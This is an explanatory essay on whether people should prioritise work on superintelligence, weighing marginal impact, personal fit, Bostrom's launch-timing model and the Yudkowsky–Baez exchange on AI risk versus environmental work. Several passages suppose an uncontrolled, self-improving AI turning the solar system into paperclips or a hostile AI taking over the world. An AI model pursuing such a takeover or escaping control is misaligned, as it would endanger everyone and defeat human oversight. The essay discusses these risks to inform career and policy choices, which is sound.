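# Should work on superintelligence come before other work, and how should each person choose their part?

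## What exactly is the choice?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one yet. Since the 1960s, some writers have held that its arrival would matter more than anything else a person could work on, and many of them have concluded that people with the right skills should work on it directly, either to bring it sooner or to make it safe. Others answer that people have different strengths, that the world's other problems remain, and that what a person contributes depends partly on what everyone else is already doing.

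Suppose a mid-career mathematician wants to do the most good over the long run. She has a secure university post, a good record in pure mathematics and perhaps twenty-five working years left. (The mathematician John Baez was in roughly this position around 2010, when he was looking for something more practical than pure mathematics.) She could help build advanced AI faster, help make it safe, help prepare laws and institutions for it, work on some other problem, or earn as much as she can and give much of it away.

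### What the options involve

People in the field call building AI faster "capabilities work", meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful, as opposed to safer. She would probably do it at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the goal she would hear most about is artificial general intelligence (AGI). This usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Definitions vary, which matters when people forecast a date for AGI. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, describes AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, a higher bar than matching them.

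Much of the case for treating this as more than ordinary engineering rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good raised the possibility in 1965. AI companies now talk about "recursive self-improvement", and here too definitions differ. The Indian Express uses the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) uses it for the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. Self-improvement in OpenAI's sense is already under way, but the kind the newspaper describes had not happened by the time of the report. Neither kind would necessarily lead to an explosion, since the gains might come slowly.

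Making AI safe mostly means alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. From about 2000 to 2014, writers often called this goal "Friendly AI". The worry behind much of this work is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

Alignment and capabilities work are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher, partly because such a system could also do safety and alignment research. If that's right, some capabilities work is safety work too. But an AI company has an interest in believing this, and a mathematician who joined for this reason would want to know how much of the system's time, and her own, went to safety.

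Preparing institutions covers law, inspection, international agreements and, less obviously, measurement. For example, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, spent about eleven weeks in 2026 going through Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the technology and its risks comes from the AI companies themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Someone who is good with incomplete data could contribute here without building AI systems or aligning them.

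Working on another problem might mean working on climate change, infectious disease or mathematics. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Choosing it doesn't commit someone to a view about which problem matters most, because the money can go to either alignment research or malaria nets.

She doesn't have to settle on one of these for life, but what she does first will affect her career capital, the skills, connections and reputation that make later work more valuable. She already has plenty of it in mathematics, but only some of it would carry over to machine learning. A few years of retraining would be worthwhile only if there is still work for people like her by then, so her choice depends in part on how far AI has progressed.

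By late 2026, AI could do some research tasks itself. OpenAI estimated that in October its coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own, succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR, as quoted by The Indian Express, estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ramez Naam is less impressed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he sets the standard at an 80% success rate and finds that OpenAI's agents can meet it on tasks of about 16 minutes. These figures are compatible, because an agent that completes nearly half of the longer tasks still fails at the rest, and somebody has to check which ones failed.

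### Three claims

Arguments about the mathematician's choice often run three claims together:

(a) Superintelligence matters more than other problems.

(b) One more person adds more there than elsewhere.

(c) This particular person adds more there than elsewhere.

Only (c) determines what she should do, and it does not follow from (a). Even if (a) is certain, the step from (a) to (b) or the step from (b) to (c) can fail.

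Claim (a) concerns a problem's size, while (b) concerns its marginal impact, which is the difference one more person or dollar makes given what others already do. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is ten times as important as some other problem, and that the good people do on a problem grows with the logarithm of how many work on it, so that every doubling of the workforce brings the same gain. One more person then adds roughly the problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. With 500 people on superintelligence and 100 on the other problem, a newcomer adds 10/500 = 0.02 on the first and 1/100 = 0.01 on the second, so a tenfold gap in importance becomes a twofold gap in marginal impact. If 2,000 people worked on superintelligence instead, she would add 10/2,000 = 0.005 there, half of what she would add on the other problem, and (b) would be false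 without any change to (a).

The result in that example depends on neglectedness, which means how few people and how little money a problem receives relative to its size. Neglectedness can change quickly. OpenAI reports that the working weeks its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly from new hires and partly from existing researchers moving over. One company's staffing doesn't show how crowded the whole field is, but it is a reason to distrust an estimate of (b) that is several years old.

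Logarithmic returns are a simplifying assumption, and real fields depart from it in both directions. A young field may need a certain number of people before it makes progress, so the next person to join could add more than the last. Or a problem may be enormous but impossible to influence. If superintelligence were going to turn out well or badly whatever anybody did, (a) could be true and working on it would still have no marginal impact.

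Getting from (b) to (c) requires facts about the person. Claim (b) is about a typical newcomer, and a 45-year-old mathematician with no machine learning experience may not be one. In the case with 500 people on superintelligence, the typical newcomer adds 0.02 there and 0.01 on the other problem. If she would be a quarter as productive as the typical newcomer on superintelligence and about average on the other problem, she would add 0.005 on superintelligence and 0.01 on the other problem, so she should work on the other problem even though (a) and (b) both hold. Conversely, if alignment turned out to need exactly her branch of mathematics, (c) could be true of her even in a field so crowded that (b) was false.

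She would also have to find out her personal fit and her replaceability. Personal fit is how productive she would be in a job compared with others likely to take it. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers, judges fit over the long term in its guide *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the work if she did not. If she takes a post that the next candidate would have filled almost as well, her direct contribution is only the difference between what the two of them would achieve in it, and she should also count whatever the next candidate does instead.

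By 2026, a machine might do the work if a newcomer didn't. OpenAI's agents, working alone, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves finished models. A newcomer who mainly watched training runs would therefore have added less in 2026 than a few years before. It's less clear what this means for someone who chooses research questions or judges results, since the agents may make her more productive instead of replacing her. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount (in a separate question, 30% of its computing power). These questions were hypothetical, so the answers don't measure what an extra colleague is worth.

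There is a serious case for going straight from (a) to (c), which depends on how much more important superintelligence is than the other problem. If it is 10,000 times as important instead of ten times, and 2,000 people still work on it, a typical newcomer adds 10,000/2,000 = 5 there and still 0.01 elsewhere, a ratio of 500 to one. Our mathematician would then do better by staying away only if she were less than one five-hundredth as productive as the typical newcomer. Someone who believes that humanity's whole future is at stake will have a gap this large or much larger in mind, and may reasonably think that crowding and fit can't close it.

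But the factor of 10,000 also multiplies the harm if she helps speed up systems that nobody yet knows how to control, and it adds nothing if her work makes no difference. The factor itself also needs an argument. Other problems affect how the long run goes too, so crediting superintelligence with all of the future and everything else with none of it assumes most of the conclusion.

Questions (b) and (c) are also difficult because "there" covers capabilities work, alignment and the preparation of institutions, which can work against each other. Two people may agree about (a), yet one joins a company to make its systems more powerful while the other lobbies to slow that company down. At least one of them is probably wrong about what helps, and their agreement about (a) doesn't settle which. The mathematician therefore has to ask (b) and (c) separately for each kind of work, and work out whether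 her contribution would help or harm before estimating how much.

So far she has been choosing alone. If she is in a group that is trying to divide up the work, comparative advantage also matters. A person has a comparative advantage in a task when she would give up less other valuable work to do it than someone else would. Absolute advantage only means being better than someone else at the task. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* points out that a person who is worse than her colleagues at everything can still have a comparative advantage in something.

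Some people reject the step from (a) to (c) outright for reasons like these. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, an essay for members of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), recommends that they choose their work by personal fit, even if that work is in a cause they don't consider a top priority.

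## Would bringing superintelligence sooner do more good than working on other problems one by one?

A friend at an AI company might argue to the mathematician that capabilities work should come first. Curing a disease, designing a cheap battery and preventing a war all take intelligence, and the world never has enough of it. A superintelligence would supply far more than people can, and on every problem at once. Bringing it forward by a year would bring forward everything it would go on to discover, whereas working on malaria brings forward only one cure. On this argument, anyone who can speed up superintelligence should do that instead of working on smaller problems.

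If the premises hold, the numbers are overwhelming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day. Suppose superintelligence would end nearly all of them as soon as it arrived. A researcher who brings forward by a year the cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people annually then saves as many lives as someone who brings superintelligence forward by 14 hours. (Whether one employee can move the date by even that much is another matter.)

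### Where the argument comes from

I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought human survival depended on the early construction of a machine cleverer than any person. Such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion, he argued, and people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If it didn't meet that condition, building it early could easily be worse than building it late.

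Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, at first argued for building it quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed to bring about the Singularity, meaning the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He meant these dates as a deadline rather than a forecast, because he thought the Singularity had to come before nanotechnology, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He also wanted supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. Within about a year he had marked much of the plan as obsolete, mainly because he now thought a small private team might need fewer resources than he had assumed.

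Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, gave moral reasons for bringing superintelligence sooner. He argued that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Waiting for a later generation wouldn't change the options, and it would condemn people now living to die of old age, possibly including his four grandparents. He listed child abuse, poverty, torture and tyranny among the things he could bear to think about because he was working to stop them: "All of it. Permanently." On this view, somebody who works on the Singularity is already working on every other problem.

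He didn't expect everyone to do the same job, though. In his example Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to write an AI, so Alice funds Bob and Bob hires Carol. He accepted that many supporters had no gift for planning and might for now have nothing to do but wait. So even this all-out version of the argument lets people contribute according to their strengths, but only within the cause, and it gives Carol no reason to work on malaria instead.

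DeepMind was founded on this idea in 2010, with the aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. This wouldn't happen immediately, he wrote, because experiments take time, data is limited, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits get in the way. He therefore asked how much an extra unit of intelligence would achieve on each task, which he called the marginal returns to intelligence.

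These returns differ a lot between problems. For example, where a vaccine already exists but nobody will pay to deliver it, the problem needs money more than new ideas. The comparison also depends on how far off superintelligence is. If it is thirty years away and nobody would otherwise cure that 100,000-a-year disease before then, a cure today saves three million people, as many as bringing superintelligence forward by about 18 days. Eighteen days is still a short time, so someone who trusts the other premises may not change their mind. Good's condition is the premise that deserves more scrutiny, because it determines whether an earlier arrival is a benefit at all.

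### How much risk is a year worth?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by spreading into space later than it could, and his numbers are the largest on either side of this debate. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, to contain 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at once, or about 10³⁸ lives a century. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10²⁸ potential lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

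Bostrom concluded from this argument that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although it looks like the best possible argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has one billion years of future to gain, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in existential risk. Cutting that risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, or a longer one if the future is longer.

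The same calculation can also show that bringing superintelligence sooner does more harm than good. Bringing it forward by a year gains one billionth of a billion-year future, so the harm outweighs the gain if doing so raises the risk of losing that future by more than one in a billion. Nobody can estimate a risk that finely. So for a mathematician who accepts Bostrom's premises, even a small effect of her work on the risk matters far more than its effect on the date. Later authors have mostly adopted this part of his argument. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for effective altruists, they typically use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from a failed expansion into space, though Bostrom's subtitle was about delay.

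These arguments don't show that AI should be slowed down. If an early superintelligence would prevent some worse catastrophe, as Yudkowsky believed about nanotechnology, then building it sooner reduces the risk, and Bostrom's arithmetic supports doing so. The arithmetic also assumes that it is a loss when people who could have existed never do, so someone who thinks that not creating a happy person harms nobody can ignore the numbers in the last three paragraphs.

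Bostrom also considered that position, which philosophers call person-affecting because it concerns the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to see the benefits of advanced technology, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of them. That is a terrible loss, but he thought it comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so the choice of where to work would depend on where a person was best placed to contribute. But if some people alive today might live to benefit, they have a reason to want the technology soon, because otherwise they will die before it arrives.

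### The people who die waiting

Bostrom's 2026 paper develops this last thought but leaves out future generations. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. Superintelligence might lead to medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

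The 97% is so high mostly because 1,400 years raises the average so much. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the version on an online forum, he calls this only "plausible", which better fits the strength of the argument.

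Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose that 2.5% of people die each year, a constant rate that would give them 40 more years on average, and that launching today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. Each year of delay cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. If the launch happens now, the expected number of survivors is 80 out of every 100 people. After a year the risk has fallen to 18%, but only 97.5 of the 100 are still alive, so the expected number is 97.5 × 0.82 = 79.95. The lower risk almost exactly offsets the deaths during that year. The best launch date is between these two, and Bostrom calculates a wait of 8.1 months.

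His formula is easier to interpret when rearranged. Call the yearly death rate before launch m₀, the rate after a successful launch m₁, and the continuous rate at which the risk falls r. The best moment to launch is when the remaining risk reaches (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). In the example this is (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105), or about 0.19. So people who cared only about their expected years of life would launch with a 19% chance of killing everybody. Other starting points give these waiting times in Bostrom's basic model:

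| Yearly cut in remaining risk | 5% risk at start | 20% risk at start | 50% risk at start | 80% risk at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and safety research makes moderate progress, because waiting is pointless if the research achieves little and soon becomes unnecessary if it achieves a lot.

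The result depends heavily on the death rate, and 2.5% is too high for the next few years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion people. Most people have a low death rate now and a much higher one in old age, but his model spreads the deaths evenly over time. Using the actual rate in the same formula raises the best wait in the example from eight months to about eleven years, with a risk of about 6% at launch. About 86 people in 100 would then survive, compared with 80 if the launch came immediately. The true best wait would be a little under eleven years, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but still far longer than eight months.

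Other assumptions also change the answer. When Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3% annually, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. When he also assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch at once. Even with the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, the best delay ranges from zero to eleven years, which is too wide a range for our mathematician to use in deciding whether to hurry.

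Critics on the forum mostly objected to the framework. Jan Kulveit argued that existing people care about more than their own years of life, such as their children's happiness and the world not ending. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. That seems a fair defence of studying it, but it also means that the waiting times aren't advice about what humanity should do.

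He argues that if people expected medicine to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could accept putting off superintelligence for perhaps 50 years, with fewer deaths than ten years of waiting would bring at today's rates. Work on ageing therefore also matters for decisions about superintelligence, because if it succeeded, far fewer people would die while everybody waited until AI was safe.

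Bostrom suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means quickly reaching a system capable of superintelligence and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once such a system exists and they can test it directly. This is a more careful reason for capabilities work than the one our mathematician's friend gave her, but it depends on the pause happening, and she is unlikely to decide whether it does. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. A company with that lead has little time to pause before a competitor overtakes it.

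### Which technology comes first?

Good's condition was that the machine be docile. Yudkowsky at first thought no one needed to ensure any such condition, because a superintelligence would be good anyway. By 2001, when he revised the *Principles*, he still thought a superintelligent mind would probably be super-ethical, but he no longer knew whether that would mean kindness or love as people understand them.

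He had given up the belief entirely by December 2004. Yudkowsky (2004) explained how he had gone wrong in a reply to the essay *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. When he was young, his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and still thought so in 2004, but in defending the connection he had extended it to machines, where it needn't hold.

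This does more to explain why he made the mistake than why it was a mistake. His other reason comes from engineering. He had once hoped to try promising algorithms until something worked. He came to think that a Friendly AI has to be made friendly on purpose, which meant using only methods whose workings he understood and fitting them into a complete theory. Those restrictions make a safe AI harder to build than an unsafe one, so somebody less careful could first build a machine that improves itself rapidly and, in his example, turns the solar system into paperclips. He now wrote that what mattered was for someone to build a safe AI before anyone built an unsafe one.

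For our mathematician, this makes the order in which technologies arrive more important than the date of any one of them. Suppose an uncontrolled, self-improving AI is ten years away and the methods for controlling it are twelve years away. Speeding up AI by one year, without helping on control, widens the gap from two years to three. Speeding up the control methods by three years would make them ready a year before the AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, either by advancing the former or by holding back the latter.

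In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, but he opposed holding nanotechnology back. He expected a ban in the western democracies to leave the technology to rogue states or terrorists, and he feared that a law against nanotechnology would become a model for laws against AI. He also couldn't rule out that AI would need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. These are good objections to suppressing a technology, but they are much weaker against advancing a protective one, since a person can work on control methods without stopping anybody else.

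A difficulty with that approach is that safety improvements can lead people to launch sooner instead of at lower risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised to find how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Bostrom's formula shows how this can happen. If the death rate is still 2.5% and the risk still falls by a tenth each year, a breakthrough that lowers the starting risk from 30% to 20% brings the best launch date almost four years closer. People alive now are better off because fewer of them die waiting, but the risk of extinction at launch is 19%, the same as before. Safety work reduces that risk only if somebody resists using the improvement to launch sooner,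 or if the work also speeds up later safety progress.

### The fights that seem smaller

The discussion so far has assumed that it doesn't matter who chooses when to launch and how much risk to accept. Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric and a persistent critic of the Singularity movement, saw this as the central mistake. In *A Superlative Schema*, Carrico (2007) compared the movement's hopes to the attributes of God, with superintelligence in place of omniscience and superabundance in place of perfect goodness. He argued that each hope gets whatever sense it has from an ordinary political counterpart, which people leave out when they talk only about the grand version. Very long lives depend on healthcare and public policy, and abundance depends on public investment and enterprise directed at the general welfare.

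He proposed instead what he called technodevelopmental social struggle, meaning democratic argument over how technology develops and whom it serves. He saw nothing to gain from giving up "the urgencies of today" for an idealised future, or from siding with those already in power to secure a place in it. If he is right, the fights over healthcare, law or public spending that Carol is supposed to leave alone help determine who will control the machine she is building and who will benefit from it.

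An anonymous commenter replied that nobody can rank today's struggles without a picture of the future. If there were a good chance that today's five-year-olds, but not today's fifty-year-olds, would live to be a thousand, that would be a reason to put more effort into preventing deaths among the young. Carrico answered that he had nothing against foresight, provided it grew out of present struggles and reflected the variety of people with a stake in the outcome. This concedes that forecasts can count, so the disagreement is partly about how likely superintelligence is, and Carrico's theological comparison doesn't settle that.

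In the comments on another of his posts, *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a commenter known as Utilitarian cited Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* as a reason to give less weight to near-term welfare. Another, jimf, saw this as an invitation to fanaticism and quoted Bertrand Russell's advice that, where a mistake would be disastrous, one should act only on what is probably true. Utilitarian replied that this would rule out nearly all political action, because the probability that one person changes a policy is usually closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. It would rule out working on malaria or cancer for the same reason. The reply is a good one, and it applies equally to Carrico's democratic struggle. The mathematician needs more than long odds to choose one unlikely project over another.

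Carrico's point about control still holds, and it doesn't depend on scepticism about superintelligence. The more powerful a technology is, the more it matters who directs it. Yudkowsky avoided this conclusion in 2000 by assuming, with little evidence, that the forces involved would be far too large for ideological differences between people to matter, and so would treat all of humanity alike. A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper worried instead that powerful people would align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude permanently. Bostrom's comparison of long life with sudden death leaves out this outcome.

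If that could happen, some causes that seem smaller are part of the work on superintelligence. A campaign for independent courts or open government might affect who can seize control of a powerful AI, and someone good at such campaigns may do more there than in a laboratory. But it is hard to see how a campaign to save a local library would affect who controls AI, though it may be worth joining for other reasons.

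### The calls to slow down in 2026

By 2026, some of the people building AI were asking for it to slow down. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for a slowdown in July, and in September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to accept evaluators whatever its competitors did. But evaluators alone don't slow development, and the measures that would slow it require rivals to agree.

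Amodei was an unlikely person to make this appeal. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier criticised one of Amodei's papers alongside Bostrom's paper on timing. He read both as arguments for speeding AI up, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, doubted that he would live to 65 if the race continued. In Bostrom's model, people his age have more reason than the young to want superintelligence soon, but Häggström thinks the risk is too high for that to matter.

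Others rejected the calls to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

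Bostrom lists many better arguments against a pause than a promise of that sort. A pause that comes too early may look pointless afterwards and make people unwilling to pause when it would help. Work may move to less scrupulous developers, as Yudkowsky predicted would happen if nanotechnology were banned, or into military projects that escape the rules. Computing hardware may keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ends. A temporary halt may also become permanent. Bostrom calls these possibilities plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and he accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money into safety research.

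Bostrom finds a delay by a single leading company relatively attractive, since it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Meta's delay also needed nobody else's agreement, though Meta didn't have to be in the lead to do it. For anyone who thinks safety research needs years, the automatic ending is the main drawback of a delay by the leader. With leads of only a few months, a company acting alone could at best manage the eight-month wait in his example, and certainly not the eleven years that follow from the actual death rate.

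## Must a talented person put AI risk before causes such as climate change?

In late 2008, the mathematician John Baez asked himself whether he should do more to help save the planet. In *Science and the Environment*, Baez (2008) wondered what a mathematical physicist could do about the ecological crisis that a biologist or a politician couldn't do better. In 2010, as he later told Physics Forums, he gave up his research on n-categories, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and started the Azimuth Project to get scientists and engineers working on environmental problems. He still wasn't sure what his part should be, so he began interviewing people who might help him decide.

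One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by then was trying to make superintelligence safe rather than make it arrive sooner. Baez told him that he saw a mass extinction under way and wanted to do something about it, however small. He added that if AI was going to arrive too late to help, perhaps he should concentrate on short-term solutions. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know exactly where Baez should go in life, but that it wasn't environmentalism. Baez published the exchange in 2011.

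### Yudkowsky's argument

His answer was long, but it comes down to four premises:

1. People's feelings about a problem don't grow with its size, so nobody should use them to choose between causes.
2. It matters very little whether 95% or 80% of today's species survive the century, compared with whether intelligent life survives.
3. Millions of people already work on the environment, and almost nobody works on Friendly AI.
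4. Baez isn't so much better suited to environmental work that his talents make up the difference.

Yudkowsky concluded that the product of scope, marginal impact and Baez's comparative advantage could not be at its highest for environmentalism.

To support the first premise, he cited a survey about birds drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. One explanation is that people picture a single bird with oil on its wings and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. In another study, residents of four American states would pay only 22% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one.

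These results are a good reason to distrust feelings about how big a problem is, but they don't show which problem is bigger. People also judge small probabilities badly. *People neglect small probability events*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with gambles in which the prize doubled with each toss of a coin. Students valued the gambles about equally once the top prize was above 16 euros and the chance of winning it was below one in sixteen. Someone who multiplies by the number of birds also has to multiply by the chance of saving them. A commenter in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, a discussion on the same forum, wondered whether people find it easier to imagine ever larger stakes than ever smaller probabilities. If so, this could bias people towards AI risk.

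The second premise requires counting the whole future of intelligent life, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*. Yudkowsky knew that an environmental catastrophe might bring down civilisation. But he expected another to rise within a century or two, so he thought Baez would also have to show that ours had better long-run prospects than its successor. This is a fair demand if civilisation would recover, but Yudkowsky gave no evidence that it would.

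The third premise can favor work on AI even if we leave out the galaxies. Suppose the two problems are equally important, and a million people work on the environment but only 100 on Friendly AI. With logarithmic returns, a newcomer would add 10,000 times as much by working on AI as by working on the environment. Yudkowsky said that if ten people worked on environmentalism and millions on Friendly AI, he could see sending the next dollar to environmentalism.

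But a problem may have few people working on it because nobody knows how to start. Yudkowsky himself called Friendly AI a basic research problem that nobody yet understood, and in that situation another researcher may add nothing. "The environment" is also too broad a category to judge by the number of people working on it, because a movement of millions can include subjects that very few of them work on. The charity evaluator GiveWell's (2012) notes of a conversation with Baez record his view that environmentalists may neglect carbon capture, nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) because these seem impure.

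On the fourth premise, Yudkowsky said almost nothing about what Baez was good at. He relied on the first two factors in his product being so lopsided that the third wouldn't matter. Although his 2011 argument ruled out climate work, he didn't tell Baez to work on AI, which he thought most people couldn't do effectively. He suggested looking at other existential risks, spreading awareness of such risks and of careful reasoning, or working extra hours and giving the money to whichever cause did the most good per dollar.

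### What Baez answered, and what he did

Baez called this "ably argued" and saved his reply for later. He had asked about timing, and Yudkowsky had said that timing hardly affected his own decisions. If forced, Yudkowsky would have given a median estimate of around 2030, but he thought humanity had to solve Friendly AI at some point.

Baez wanted to know whether AI would come soon enough to save the species now dying out, and for that purpose a late arrival is useless. Yudkowsky was thinking of AI as a danger, which can be just as bad if it arrives late. But the date still matters to somebody choosing work, because research done decades early may prepare for the wrong kind of AI. In 2012, Baez told GiveWell that AI safety would be important in the future but that climate change and resource shortages were more pressing. He saw no sign that powerful AI was near, and he doubted that the first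 such system would be based on logic, like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. He was right to doubt it, since the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. He also regarded peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to fall, as one of society's biggest problems, but that concern has held up less well than his concern about climate change.

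Baez also said that with billions of people, not everybody has to do the same thing, and that it is best to work on several problems at once. This is true of humanity as a whole, but one person can't use it to decide which problem to work on. If anything, it is a reason to choose the one with too few people, which in 2011 was AI risk. To defend his own choice, Baez needed some reason to think that environmental work was short of people like him.

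Baez's reason was that he had spent 40 years getting good at mathematics. When a commenter assumed that he had listened politely to Yudkowsky and gone back to his old life, Baez replied in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer* that the interview had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense". He thought it made sense for him to work only on something new, and that it should involve mathematics. So the argument about crowding did change his plans, but he stayed with the same cause and moved to a less crowded part of it.

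In *What To Do*, Baez (2011) returned to the subject after a reader asked about the millions of bright people already working on the environment. He thought the Azimuth Project was unconventional enough to be worth trying, though it might "fall flat on its face". Its most visible part was network theory, a step towards the mathematics he thought people would need to understand many kinds of complex systems. He said he wasn't satisfied, because it is hard to know how best to proceed when you are trying to help the world instead of just having fun.

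By 2012 Baez had two projects. One recast applied problems in language that would appeal to pure mathematicians, using parallels such as the one between quantum field theory and population biology, which is little known because few people know both fields. The other explained climate models online with interactive programs. He wanted both projects to bring more brainpower to practical problems, so a fair estimate of his impact would include the people he recruited. Baez (2010), in *Azimuth*, had already praised students for being easily activated, meaning that they can hear about something, only half understand it, and still want to work on it. Network theory was still his main research in 2016, according to Physics World's *Web life* (2016). Nobody can say how this compares with what he would have done in the same years on Friendly AI, but few other people could have explained quantum field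 theory to population biologists.

Baez's remaining argument was about risk. He might prefer a high chance of doing a small good, such as teaching mathematics to students, to a tiny chance of doing a vast one, such as preventing a hostile AI from taking over the world. He thought neither preference need be irrational. A commenter called this confused, citing a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if to maximise the average of a quantity called utility, so the commenter thought it made no sense to be cautious about utility itself. Baez answered that the theorem assumes a person can list and rank the options, which somebody changing career can't do.

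Even if Baez was wrong about that, the theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't require utility to rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. A person who cares less about the second million lives than about the first could choose to teach and still meet every condition. That person would, however, need to defend the moral view that a life counts for less because somebody has saved many others. One participant in *People neglect small probability events* defended this kind of discounting. Another replied that with billions of people already in the world, two lives must be worth almost exactly twice as much as one, unless the rescuer cares about having saved them personally.

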